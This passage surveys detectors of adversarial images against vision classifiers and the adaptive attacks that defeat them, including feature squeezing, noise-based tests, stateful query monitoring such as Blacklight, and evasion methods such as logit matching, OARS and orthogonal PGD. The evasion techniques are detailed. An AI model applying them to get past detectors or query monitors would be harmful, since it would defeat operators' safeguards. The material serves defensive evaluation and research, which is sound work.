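A false positive rate measured on one source of clean data may also not hold for another. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) describes a detector of adversarial inputs to classifiers that sort particle collisions. The researchers trained it only on simulated collisions, clean and perturbed, then tested it on real data recorded in 2012 by the CMS experiment at CERN. At decision thresholds above 0.8, the detector accepted about 80% of the real collisions as clean, but it classed some of the rest as adversarial although nobody had perturbed them. It also consistently classed some clean simulated collisions as adversarial, so chance differences between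 training runs can't explain those errors.

### Training a verifier against its own attacker

One response is to train the detector on whatever attack currently works best against it, as Metzen and colleagues did, so that q keeps changing during training. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) use a version of this idea in *Learning to Verify*. They keep the classifier fixed and train a copy of it, the verifier, to recover the true label of perturbed images. If the classifier labels an image "gibbon" and the verifier gives "gibbon" a low probability, the system rejects the image. They set the probability threshold for each class so that the system rejects about 5% of clean images.

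The training images come from a seven-step PGD attack designed to push the classifier towards a chosen wrong class, push the verifier away from the true class, and make the image's internal features resemble those of the wrong class. For the last aim, Vashagh and Razavi-Far select up to 256 features per class that best separate real members from adversarial imitations, and call these features' typical values on clean images the class's signature. The finished system doesn't need the signatures.

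They tested the verifier on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and STL-10 (larger photographs of ten kinds of object). The attacks, all designed to fool the classifier and the verifier together, were PGD, Auto-PGD, AutoAttack followed by PGD steps against the verifier, and an L2 attack in the style of Carlini and Wagner. On CIFAR-10, 57% of the successful PGD attacks got past the verifier. The same attack, aimed at older detectors, got past them at least 98% of the time. One of these detectors, which used a simplified Mahalanobis distance, caught none of the attacks.

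Auto-PGD and the AutoAttack version had success rates within half a percentage point of PGD's, although the verifier had not been trained on them. This is weak evidence of generality, because all three search for the same kind of image within the same L∞ limit of 8/255. L2 attacks got past the verifier 96% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 95% on SVHN.

The L2 test changed both the distance metric and the size of the perturbation. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 change of at most √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74 in a CIFAR-10 image, but the L2 attack could go up to 3.0. The high success rates may therefore partly reflect larger perturbations. On STL-10, only 38% of L2 attacks succeeded, fewer than with PGD. If Vashagh and Razavi-Far used the STL-10 images at their full size of 96 by 96 pixels, the L∞ budget allowed an L2 change of up to 5.2, so the L2 attack was the more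 restricted of the two.

Training against the detector-aware attack accounted for nearly all of the improvement in detection. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, leaving it out raised the share of attacks that got through from 54% to 99.8%. The signatures improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images but did not improve detection. A version trained without them had a higher AUC in every paired comparison, and on CIFAR-10 it let through 51% of PGD attacks, compared with 57% for the version trained with them.

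### Moving a detector to a new classifier

A detector that reads a classifier's features may stop working when the developer replaces the classifier, because the new network represents images differently. When *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reused a detector on a new network without retraining, the AUC was only 0.299. Because this is below 0.5, the detector usually scored clean images as more suspicious than adversarial ones. The patterns it had learned were specific to the old network, even though the attack was similar and the images were of the same kind.

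GraphRectify keeps part of the old detector and adapts the rest to a new classifier. It summarises the features at each of four stages of the network as a list of 128 numbers, measures how similar the lists are to one another, and uses the lists and similarities to detect whether the image is adversarial. The part that makes this decision stays fixed, and the developer trains only the layers that produce the summaries and a small component that corrects them, using the old network's summaries of the same image as a guide. The system therefore has to run both networks on every image.

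The detector learned from ordinary PGD examples. The final tests used versions of FGSM, PGD, Auto-PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack that targeted the classifier and the detector together, all with an L∞ budget of 8/255. GraphRectify's AUC averaged 0.877 across CIFAR-10, STL-10 and SVHN, three changes of network and different amounts of training data, compared with 0.840 for a new detector trained from scratch. With only 1% of the training data, training from scratch did better, with an AUC of 0.789 against GraphRectify's 0.764. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, GraphRectify was 71% accurate.

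The attacks may not have been as strong as they could have been. GraphRectify's AUC was 0.836 against single-step FGSM, 0.874 against 20 steps of PGD and 0.912 against 100 steps of the Auto-PGD version. More steps should help an attacker, yet the longer attacks were easier to detect. One possible cause is that every attack gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and evading the detector. The longer attacks may have kept raising the classifier's loss after it had made a mistake, making them easier to detect. Metzen's static detector did worst at particular values of σ, so an evaluator should try several weights. The comparison between GraphRectify and the other detectors may still hold, but an attacker who tuned the weights might lower all the scores.

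### Testing batches instead of single inputs

A statistical test on a batch of inputs needs no attack examples. It checks whether the batch comes from the same distribution as a set of known clean inputs. Grosse and colleagues used a test called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which in effect compares the averages of the two sets after transforming the data. They found that 50 adversarial examples were often enough for the test to detect a difference. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their own attack and judged the test ineffective.

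Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *USAD* that comparing averages misses much of what attacks do to a classifier's features. USAD instead compares how widely the features of clean reference inputs and new inputs are spread, and how they react to small random noise. It combines these two measures into one score. To set the threshold, it pools the two sets of inputs, divides them at random many times, and recalculates the score each time. It raises an alarm if the score for the original sets is above 95% of these, which keeps the chance of a false alarm on a clean batch to at most 5%.

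Zhou and colleagues tested USAD on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet against FGSM, the basic iterative method, PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack. Against PGD on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 4/255, USAD detected every batch of ten adversarial images, while a recent MMD test detected 29% of them. They also designed a version of PGD to fool the classifier while keeping the test score low. USAD still detected 82% of batches of ten and 99.8% of batches of twenty. For a test that measured only the spread of the features, this attack cut the detection rate on batches of ten from 100% to 19%.

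These batches contained only adversarial images. When Zhou and colleagues mixed ordinary PGD images with clean ones in batches of 50, USAD detected 90% of batches that were 60% clean, but only 35% of those that were 80% clean. An attacker who needs just one image to get through can send it among ordinary traffic, where the test is unlikely to detect it. An alarm also doesn't identify which inputs are adversarial, or even show that there was an attack, since a harmless change in the incoming images can alter the same statistics.

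## Detecting attacks by perturbing inputs again or watching queries

Detectors trained on attack examples learn the traces those attacks leave. Developers can instead base a detector on how attacks work. Such a detector can slightly change an incoming image and measure how the classifier's output responds, or monitor the queries sent to a service for signs that somebody is searching for an adversarial example.

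### Feature squeezing

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) proposed classifying each image twice, once as it arrives and once after removing fine detail. If the two predictions differ by more than a set threshold, the system rejects the image. Removing detail should not change the prediction for a real image of a gibbon, but if an attack has altered an image of a panda so that the model classifies it as a gibbon, the prediction may change back to panda.

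One way to remove detail is to use fewer brightness levels. To reduce an image to i bits, the system multiplies each pixel value by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds to a whole number and divides by 2ⁱ − 1. With 4 bits, a pixel value of 0.52 becomes 8/15, or about 0.533. If an attacker adds 8/255, raising the original value to about 0.551, it still becomes 8/15, so the change disappears. But rounding can enlarge a change that carries a value past a rounding point, so it erases only part of a perturbation.

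A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours. This works well against L0 attacks, which make large changes to a few scattered pixels. Against one such attack on CIFAR-10, a 2-by-2 median filter restored the correct label for 88% of the images, while reducing the colour depth to 4 bits restored it for 7%.

Across eleven attacks, the CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 2% of perturbed images correctly without a median filter and 77% with one. But the filter lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.8% to 89.3%, so the filtered image is more useful for comparison with the original than as a replacement for it. Relying on a filter alone would also be risky. For example, if a system reduces every image to pure black and white, an attacker can submit one that looks plain grey, with each pixel at 0.49 or 0.51, and the filter will turn it into whatever picture the attacker wants.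 Comparing the predictions for the original and filtered images would easily catch this.

Xu and colleagues combined several filters into one detector. It caught 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with about 5% false positives. All eleven attacks were oblivious to the detector, and each used only 100 images per dataset.

The results also depended heavily on the attack. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, note that on CIFAR-10 feature squeezing detected every example from the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack but only 55% of those from L∞ PGD. The Carlini-Wagner attack makes the smallest change it can, so a little smoothing often undoes it. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger settings of existing attacks, which make larger changes, got past the combined detector with little visible distortion.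 Xu and colleagues had argued that larger changes might make the images unrecognisable.

### Counting the steps to another label

A detector can also attack each incoming image and measure how hard it is to change the label. In *Attack as Defense*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021) reason that training pushes ordinary images well away from the decision boundary, while attackers who want a small perturbation stop just after crossing it. An adversarial example should therefore be unusually easy to push into another class, often back into its true one.

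They first checked this with CLEVER, which estimates the smallest change that would alter an image's label. On 100 MNIST images, the average estimate was 3.56 for clean images, 0.11 for FGSM examples and 0.0004 for Carlini-Wagner examples. On CIFAR-10, the gap between FGSM examples and clean images was much smaller, at 0.27 compared with 0.39. CLEVER could take about 1,150 seconds for a single CIFAR-10 image, which is far too slow for a working detector.

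Zhao and colleagues therefore ran ordinary iterative attacks on each image and counted the steps until the label changed. FGSM is no use for this because it always takes one step. If c is the number of steps for a new image, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for clean images, the detector computes

z = (c − μ) / σ

and flags the image if z is below a threshold. A threshold of −1.28 wrongly flags about 10% of clean images. Setting it requires no attack examples, although the developers still have to choose which attack to run.

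On CIFAR-10, the basic iterative method needed an average of 14 queries to change the label of an adversarial example and 65 to change that of a clean image. With the threshold at 35 queries, the detector caught 93% of adversarial examples. But Zhao and colleagues chose this threshold to match an older detector that accepted only 74% of clean images, so their detector may have wrongly flagged up to 26% of them. The new detector did better on MNIST, catching 99.8% of adversarial examples and accepting at least 89.7% of clean images.

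The assumption that adversarial examples lie closer to a decision boundary than clean images doesn't hold for every attack. Roth and colleagues measured the L2 distance from CIFAR-10 images to the nearest decision boundary and found an average of 0.37 for PGD examples and 0.27 for clean images, so the PGD examples were slightly harder to push into another class. This is probably because PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, which can move the image well past the boundary.

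Zhao and colleagues accept that an attacker could get past the detector by making more robust adversarial examples, but expect this to require visible changes. The PGD examples that Roth and colleagues measured stayed within a budget of 8/255, which gives some reason to doubt that. Zhao and colleagues also tested their detector together with adversarial training and a second detector for large perturbations. They report that this combination cut the success rate of their adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 from 72% to 0%, which doesn't show that counting steps would be enough by itself.

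### The Odds are Odd

Roth and colleagues added random noise to each image and measured how the classifier's logits changed. They expected noise to have little consistent effect on a clean image but to move an adversarial example back towards its true class.

Suppose the classifier labels an image x as class y. For every other class i, the test computes

Sᵢ(x) = E[ zᵢ(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ) ] + [ z_y(x) − zᵢ(x) ]

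where z is a logit, δ is random noise and E is the average over many samples of noise. The result shows how much class i gains on class y when the test adds noise. The test then adjusts for how much this normally varies between clean images, and flags the image if the result for any class is above a threshold.

On CIFAR-10, the test detected 99.1% of PGD examples and wrongly flagged 0.2% of clean images. On five ImageNet classifiers, it detected at least 99.6%, with at most 1.9% false positives. With a second step, trained on attack examples to recover the true label, the CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 92.7% of PGD examples correctly.

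Roth and colleagues also evaluated the test against an attacker who knows about it. Since the test relies on noise, the attacker used noise averaging (EOT), computing each PGD step from 100 noisy copies of the image. The detection rate fell to 71.4%, with 4.5% false positives. Roth and colleagues concluded that even an attacker who knew about the defence could not evade it.

Tramèr and colleagues found out why this attack was so weak by looking at the two parts of the formula separately. An image can get a high score from either part. The first measures instability and is large if noise often makes the classifier switch to class i. The second measures confidence and is large if the classifier strongly prefers class y before any noise is added.

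The invented figures below show this for four images that a classifier labels as gibbons. A negative number in the instability column means that the classifier still scores gibbon higher than panda after the test adds noise.

| Image | Instability | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gibbon | −4.3 | 5 | 0.7 |
| Panda disguised with PGD | −6 | 12 | 6 |
| Panda disguised with the smallest possible change | 4 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
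| Panda given the logits of a real gibbon | −4 | 5 | 1 |

A threshold of 3 would catch the second and third images. PGD maximises the classifier's confidence, making it far higher than it is for real photographs. An attack that looks for the smallest change, such as Carlini-Wagner, leaves the image so close to the boundary that a little noise can change its label. Noise averaging makes PGD examples more stable, but the test can still detect the classifier's abnormally high confidence in them.

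To get past the test, an adversarial example needs ordinary values for both. Tramèr and colleagues picked a real image xₜ from another class and used PGD to minimise

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

so that the perturbed image had almost the same logits as the real one. This always fooled the classifier, within the same budget of 8/255. The test detected only 17% of these images when it used one source of noise. A more expensive version with ten sources detected just 10%. With ten sources there are more ways to flag a clean image by mistake, so each threshold has to be less sensitive. When Tramèr and colleagues added noise averaging to the logit matching, detection fell to 0%.

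### Retraining the detector on the new attack

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently found almost the same attack. They calculated the average logits of each class, with and without noise, and made adversarial examples that imitated both. The original test, which had detected 96.6% of ordinary adversarial examples at a false positive rate of 1%, detected at most 0.3% of these.

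Before designing this attack, they had strengthened the test by training a small neural network to detect adversarial examples from the logits. The network could learn patterns that the original formula missed. It did much better than the formula against noise-averaged attacks but caught none of the imitations. At one noise level, it caught 74.9% of the noise-averaged attacks, while the formula caught 3.6%, both with 1% false positives.

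Training the network on the imitations raised its detection rate to 62.7%, with 5% false positives. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the new detector reduced that rate to 1.7%. Hosseini and colleagues then repeated the cycle 25 times, each time creating new attacks against the current detector and training it on them. The last detector caught 83.1% of the imitations but only 2.9% of new attacks designed against it. At the same threshold it flagged 5% of clean images, so it was more likely to flag a clean image than one of these new attacks.

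Repeated training had worked better for Metzen and colleagues, whose detector stayed more than 70% accurate. But their attacker could change each pixel value by only one brightness level, while Hosseini and colleagues allowed eight. The detector of Metzen and colleagues also used a middle layer of the classifier, which may be harder to imitate than the ten logits of a CIFAR-10 classifier.

The noise test detected side effects of particular attacks. PGD produces excessive confidence and minimal-change attacks produce instability, but an image can fool a classifier without either. Hosseini and colleagues note that a classifier can be accurate whether or not its logits behave as the test assumes, so an attacker can imitate the logits of clean images and still cause a misclassification.

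Both successful attacks used ordinary classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues point out that matching another image's logits is hard on an adversarially trained classifier, and they leave open how well the noise test would work with one. If it did work, the adversarial training might be much of the reason.

### Combining two opposite criteria

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, tried to close off both ways of escaping such tests. Their detector accepts an image only if it meets two conditions:

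- The classifier's probabilities change little under random noise.
- An attack can move the image into another class within a set number of steps.

Zhao and colleagues flag images that are too easy to attack, but the second condition of Hu and colleagues rejects images that are too hard to attack. They use this condition because real photographs are usually stable under random noise but still have a decision boundary close by in some direction. If an attacker pushes an image far past the boundary to make it stable, the image should fail the second condition, and if the attacker stops just past the boundary, it should fail the first.

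The detector's developers tested it against an adaptive attack that summed four losses. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any search could lower all four at once, and suspected that the loss for fooling the classifier would dominate the others. They also found it odd that, at a budget of 0.1, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy loss and more than 32% with a logit-based loss, since the choice of loss usually makes a difference of only a few percentage points.

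The gap arose because the code's version of PGD left out the sign function, so the size of each step depended on the size of the gradient. The gradient of cross-entropy can be 100,000 times smaller when a classifier is very confident than when it is undecided, so the attack hardly changes the input. The detector used the same version of PGD to count steps for its second condition, which made the count a poor measure of the distance to the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues think the defence would probably have worked better with standard PGD.

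Their own attack avoids combining losses. It first makes an adversarial example x′ that the classifier labels with high confidence, then searches along the straight line between that image and the original x:

x_α = αx′ + (1 − α)x

The image is the confident adversarial example at α = 1 and the original at α = 0. If an image on the line is stable under noise but too far from the boundary, the attack moves closer to it. If the image is close enough but unstable, the attack moves away again. If it fails both conditions, the attack restarts with a new adversarial example.

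They had first tried 1,000 values of α for each image. This was slow because the detector runs its own attack every time it checks an image, and that search sometimes missed values of α below 0.0001. A binary search halves the remaining range with each check, so it can reach that precision in 14 checks. With binary search, the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the adversarial examples.

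Each condition rules out many adversarial examples, but some within the perturbation budget satisfy both. Combining the conditions therefore did not protect the classifier.

### Watching for the search

All these detectors check a single finished image. A malware author may need only one program to get past the scanner, so a detector that checks each file separately has to catch every attempt. Xu and colleagues point out that the operator of an online service is better placed if it can also detect the attacker's failed attempts.

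A black-box attacker who sees only a model's labels may have to send tens of thousands of very similar queries, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026). To make an adversarial example for an undefended model, the HopSkipJump attack took about 20,000 to 24,000 queries, and the Boundary Attack took 30,000 to 35,000. A service can store past queries and look for these long runs of near-copies, which is called stateful detection.

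Chen, Carlini and Wagner introduced the idea in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020). Their system converts each image into a shorter list of numbers, designed so that similar images get similar lists, and measures how far the list is from those of earlier queries from the same account. An attacker can evade the original version by spreading the queries over several accounts.

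Blacklight, which Li, Shan and colleagues published in 2022, compares each query with those from all accounts. To do this quickly, it works as follows:

1. Round the pixel values coarsely. If the rounding step is 50, for example, values from 100 to 149 all count as the same.
2. Cut the image into short runs of values, called windows.
3. Turn each window into a hash, a short code that is the same for identical windows and almost certainly different for any others.
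4. Compare a random selection of the hashes with those stored from earlier queries, and flag the image if enough of them match.

Changing a pixel value from 120 to 123 makes no difference after rounding, so successive queries in an attack usually share many hashes. The service can look up a hash almost instantly, without comparing whole images.

### Getting past similarity checks

The hashing that makes Blacklight fast also makes it vulnerable, because changing a single rounded value completely changes a window's hash. Lee and colleagues picked one value at random in each window-sized block of the image and raised or lowered it by the rounding step. With windows of 20 values, this changes about 154 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. The image stays similar, but most of its hashes no longer match. When they added these changes to the queries of a Boundary Attack, the attack evaded Blacklight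 and still produced an adversarial example with little distortion.

Feng, Hooda and colleagues developed a more general method, Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023). The attacker first sends test queries and uses the detector's responses to estimate how different two images must be for the service to accept both. The attacker then runs an existing attack, modified to keep its queries at least that far apart.

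Lee and colleagues ran OARS against Blacklight on 20 images from each dataset, with a limit of 50,000 queries per image. On ImageNet, the HopSkipJump version succeeded on 35% of images and the Boundary Attack version on 55%. Neither succeeded on CIFAR-10. The samples are small, but the ImageNet results show that Blacklight can fail against an attacker who studies its responses.

The operator could respond by flagging queries that are less alike, but that would also flag more innocent users. A security camera, for instance, sends thousands of pictures of the same street. With its default settings, Blacklight flagged all 100 sequences of camera images in one of Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests.

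### Using the order of the answers

Lee and colleagues' own system, published in June 2026, uses a second phase to separate attacks from harmless repetition. The first phase works much like Blacklight but rounds more coarsely, and it uses secret random choices to make it harder for an attacker to predict which images will match. When it finds at least 15 similar queries, it passes them to the second phase.

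The second phase tracks the probability of the class that the model gave to the first query through later queries. During an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the probability tends to drift. It might fall from 95% to 93%, then 90%, then 86%. Lee and colleagues expect it to vary without a pattern for harmless images that happen to look alike. The system applies the Ljung-Box test, a standard test of whether values in a series are correlated with earlier ones, and flags the queries if the p-value is below 0.025. The service can run this test even when it shows users only a label, because it always has access to the probabilities.

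The main experiment hid the first 50 queries of an attack among about 7,000 harmless images, including 2,000 camera pictures. Lee and colleagues set the thresholds using Square Attack alone, then tested the system on that attack and four others. The table shows the averages, including Blacklight's results at its default settings and after tuning for accuracy.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: true positives | CIFAR-10: false positives | ImageNet: true positives | ImageNet: false positives |
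|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

On average, the new system identified an attack within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, long before most attacks would succeed.

The 6% false positive rate is hard to interpret because Lee and colleagues define the term in two ways. One definition is the share of harmless queries that the system flags. That would mean about 420 false alarms out of the 7,000, compared with 50 attack queries, so most alarms would be false. The other is the share of flagged queries that are harmless, which would mean only about three false alarms.

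The camera pictures in this experiment were also in random order, which removes any gradual change that a real camera would record. In a separate test with pictures in their original order, the system flagged none of the 100 sequences. But each sequence had only 50 pictures, so the test provides little evidence about slow changes such as nightfall, which might make the probabilities drift much as an attack does.

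OARS produced no adversarial examples against the new system's first phase within 50,000 queries on either dataset. On ImageNet, OARS had HopSkipJump add random noise of up to about 18 brightness levels, compared with 8 against Blacklight. This was still too little to avoid detection. The secret random choices sometimes made similar images look different, so OARS set the noise lower than it needed to be.

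Lee and colleagues argue that any adaptive attack would need so much noise to get past the first phase that it would be useless. This is plausible for attacks that add noise everywhere, as OARS does. But their own attack on Blacklight succeeded by changing a few well-chosen values, and somebody might find a similar weakness in the new system. They also admit that an attack could still succeed even though OARS failed within 50,000 queries.

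They tested OARS only against the first phase, and the second may be easier to attack. An attacker could prepare a batch of queries from the same set of earlier answers and send them in random order, or mix in similar images that aren't part of the search. Either method might hide the drift in the probabilities. Such attacks would take more queries, but a test of the complete system should include them.

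### Attacks that the service never sees

Stateful detection works only if the attacker searches by querying the service. An attacker who has a copy of the model, for instance because its developer has published the parameters, can run the whole search on another computer and send the service one finished image. The service then has no earlier attempts to compare it with.

An attacker without a copy of the target model can train a substitute and rely on transferability. Lee and colleagues leave such attacks out of their threat model, and note that the substitute's training data must closely resemble the target's and that imitating a large model takes a lot of computation. These obstacles are real but vary from case to case. Biggio and colleagues needed only 100 labelled files to build a substitute for their PDF scanner, and those files didn't have to resemble one another. A similarity check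 would probably have treated the queries as ordinary traffic, so catching the attack would be left to a detector that examines the finished file.

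## Testing the detector against an attacker who knows it

A detector that checks finished images is tested hardest when the attacker has a copy of it and can search privately for images that evade it. Evaluators simulate this with an adaptive attack, which they design for a specific detector after its developer has completed it.

### The procedure

An adaptive attack on a detector succeeds if the perturbed image stays within the budget, the classifier gives it a wrong label and the detector doesn't flag it. An evaluator can look for such images as follows:

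1. Fix the defence, including the parameters of the classifier and detector, the detector's threshold and its false positive rate on clean images.
2. Read the paper and the code, and write down reasons why the defence might fail.
3. Write one objective that reaches its best value only when the classifier errs and the detector does not flag the image.
4. Optimise this objective with a strong iterative attack, and run every resulting image through the real defence.
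5. Find out why the remaining images failed. The classifier may still be right, the detector may still flag the image, or the optimiser may have got stuck.
6. Change the objective or the optimiser to deal with that problem, and try again.

The defence has to stay fixed during the test because retraining produces a new detector, which needs its own test. Hosseini and colleagues, for example, could still evade their detector after 25 rounds of retraining.

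Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest attack that could work, usually plain gradient descent on one well-chosen loss. Each extra term in the loss is another chance to make a mistake, and a simple attack is easier to diagnose when it fails. They also compare the adaptive attack with an oblivious one, which doesn't take the defence into account. The adaptive attack should do much better, so similar results suggest that the evaluator has adapted it badly.

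Mixup inference is a defence that blends each input with other images and averages the classifier's outputs. In testing it, its developers ran several attacks that each failed and then averaged the resulting perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues saw this as a warning sign, and they instead included the blending in the attack and computed gradients through it at every step. On CIFAR-10, their attack reduced robust accuracy from about 57% to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same network without the defence.

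### One objective for a classifier and a detector

Carlini and Wagner tested the ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose any, using their own L2 attack and working through the three levels of attacker knowledge. A detector that misses an oblivious attack has already failed, since better-informed attackers can use the same images. If an attacker with full knowledge can't succeed, one with less knowledge won't either. Testing with limited knowledge is therefore informative only if the oblivious attack fails and the fully informed one succeeds.

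For the fully informed attack, they needed to combine the classifier and the detector. They did this by treating "adversarial" as one more class. If the classifier has N classes with logits Z₁ to Z_N, and the detector returns a score D that is positive when it flags an image, the combined function is

G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for each ordinary class i, and
G(x)_N+1 = (D(x) + 1) · (largest Z(x)ⱼ) for the class "adversarial".

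Suppose a disguised panda has logits of 4 for gibbon, 2 for panda and 1 for truck. If D is 0.5, the extra logit is (1 + 0.5) × 4 = 6, the highest, so G labels the image adversarial. If the attacker lowers D to −0.5, the extra logit drops to (1 − 0.5) × 4 = 2 and G returns gibbon. As long as the largest ordinary logit is positive, G returns gibbon only if the classifier returns gibbon and the detector accepts the image. The attacker can therefore treat G as a single network and run the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack on it with gibbon as the target.

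Other formulas could express the same two conditions, but the attack also has to be able to optimise the formula it uses. If the loss varies too widely during the search, no single value of the constant c works, as happens with losses based on probabilities. Carlini and Wagner chose G because it is mostly linear in the logits and the detector's score.

### What happened to the ten detectors

All ten detection methods failed against at least one of these attacks. Three of them use principal component analysis (PCA), which describes each image as a mixture of fixed patterns, ordered by how much the training images vary along each one. The table gives results for the Carlini-Wagner attack. Where it gives two distances, the first is the average L2 change needed to fool the undefended classifier, and the second is the average needed to fool the defended one.

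| Detector or defence | Data | Oblivious attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse) | MNIST | 98.5% detected | 100% success, 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate network (Gong) | MNIST | 98% detection accuracy | 100% success, 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Network reading features (Metzen) | CIFAR-10 | 81% detected, 28% false positives | Succeeds, 0.169 → 0.227 |
| PCA of the image | MNIST | Detected | Succeeds by changing only the main components |
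| Classifier limited to main components | MNIST | No result given | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| PCA of features, first stage | CIFAR-10 | 56% detected, 40% false positives | Not needed |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | CIFAR-10 | Missed, even with 10,000 images | Not needed |
| Kernel density (Feinman) | MNIST | Detected | Succeeds, 2.05 → 3.81 |
| Dropout (Feinman) | MNIST | 75% detected | 98% success, 2.05 → 3.68 |
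| Blurring | MNIST | 80% no longer misclassified | Succeeds with no larger change |

Because this attack has no fixed limit on the size of the change, that size is a clearer measure of how much a defence helps than the success rate. Adding an extra class made the attacker's changes only about 10% larger. The feature-reading network made them 34% larger, but the perturbed images still looked identical to the originals.

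Some of the detectors had looked much better against simple attacks. Carlini and Wagner's copy of the Metzen detector caught 99% of examples made with FGSM or JSMA, an older attack that changes a few pixels. Against the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images, even though the attacker still knew nothing about the detector. The extra class and the separate network detected nearly all the simple attacks on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, for which their developers had made no claim, they could catch 70% of Carlini-Wagner examples only by flagging 40% of clean images.

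These figures come partly from Carlini and Wagner's own versions of the defences, because the developers of seven of the ten had not released their code. Carlini and Wagner also found the Metzen detector very difficult to train, and the original may have been somewhat better than their copy. This possible gap matters more for the false positive rate than for the adaptive result, which agrees with the drop that Metzen and colleagues measured when they attacked both networks.

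The PCA detector worked on MNIST for a reason that has little to do with attacks. Adversarial examples had far larger values in the last principal components than clean digits did, and Carlini and Wagner traced this to the edges of the images. MNIST digits sit in the middle of a black frame, so the border pixels are nearly always zero, and the last 74 components account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. An ordinary attack puts faint marks on the border, which show up in those components. An attacker who leaves the border alone removes this difference. On CIFAR-10, where photographs fill the whole frame, there was no detectable difference between adversarial and clean images.

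### Two detectors that needed different attacks

On CIFAR-10 the kernel density detector could not detect even an oblivious attack, because 80% of adversarial examples had a higher density than the clean images they came from. On MNIST the detector did work, so Carlini and Wagner added a penalty to the attack's loss:

max( −ln K(x′) − m, 0 )

K(x′) is the density, and m is the median of −ln K over the training images. The penalty reaches zero once the image has a higher density than half the training images, so raising the density further does not help the attack.

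The attack had two phases. The first ignored the detector and found an ordinary adversarial example, and the second altered that example until the detector accepted it. Splitting the search allowed a different value of c in each phase. To save time, the attack calculated the density from 100 random training images instead of all of them. The average change rose to 3.81, the largest among the adaptive attacks with full knowledge and large enough for people to begin to notice something odd about the digit.

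The dropout detector flags an image if the outputs vary too much between random versions of the network. Carlini and Wagner first replaced the detector's score in the combined function G with 1 + U(x) − τ, where U(x) is this variation and τ is the threshold. The attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples.

If they had stopped there, the detector would have looked moderately successful. But they found that U depends on the network's probabilities rather than its logits, so again no single value of c worked. The attack had failed because its objective was badly scaled, not because adversarial examples were lacking.

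They then dropped U from the attack altogether. Instead, they made several copies of the network, each with its own fixed set of switched-off parts, and added up their losses:

Σⱼ max( largest other logit in copy j − logit of t in copy j, −κ )

If every copy assigns the target class t with high confidence, new random copies will probably do the same, so the outputs hardly vary and the detector accepts the image. This attack got past the defence 98% of the time.

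Dropout nevertheless gave more protection than most of the other methods. On CIFAR-10 the attacker needed changes about five times as large, although people still couldn't see them. Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only defence of the ten that they had not completely broken. Their explanation is that an image has to fool many different versions of the network, which is nearly as hard as making an example that transfers to an unknown network.

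The attacks also worked when the attacker didn't know the detector's parameters. Carlini and Wagner simulated this by dividing the training data between the attacker and the defender. Against the extra-class detector, transferred examples succeeded 98% of the time with an average change of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for an undefended classifier. Against the kernel density detector, an attacker with the last 5% of the training data did as well as one who knew everything.

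### Why adding two losses can stall

Most adaptive attacks on detectors add the classifier's loss to the detector's score, with a weight λ to balance them:

L(x′) + λ · g(x′)

L falls as the classifier's output moves towards the attacker's chosen label, and g is the detector's score, which must be below zero for an image to avoid detection. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) explains why such attacks often fail even when there are images that would fool both the classifier and the detector.

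Suppose the attack lowers the detector's score from 2 to −5, but the classifier still labels the image a panda. A score just below zero would have been enough to evade the detector. The combined loss has improved a great deal, but the attacker has used much of the perturbation budget to push the score lower than necessary. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste.

A different λ might avoid the problem, but the evaluator doesn't know the right value beforehand, and for some images there may be no single value that works from the first step to the last.

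An attack on an undefended classifier avoids this difficulty because the only condition besides fooling the classifier is the perturbation budget, which PGD can enforce by clipping each pixel after every step. No similar operation can make an image pass a detector, since the detector's score depends on the image in a complicated way.

### Selective and orthogonal steps

At each step, the selective attack by Bryniarski and colleagues follows the gradient of either L or g, instead of the gradient of their sum. It uses L if the classifier does not return the target label and g if it does. The attack therefore needs no λ.

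But a step that helps to fool the classifier can make the image easier to detect, and the next step may then undo it. The attack can keep going back and forth without meeting both conditions. The orthogonal attack makes the same choice at each step but first removes the part of the gradient that would affect the other network. When the attack needs to change the label, it uses

∇L − [ (∇L · ∇g) / ‖∇g‖² ] ∇g

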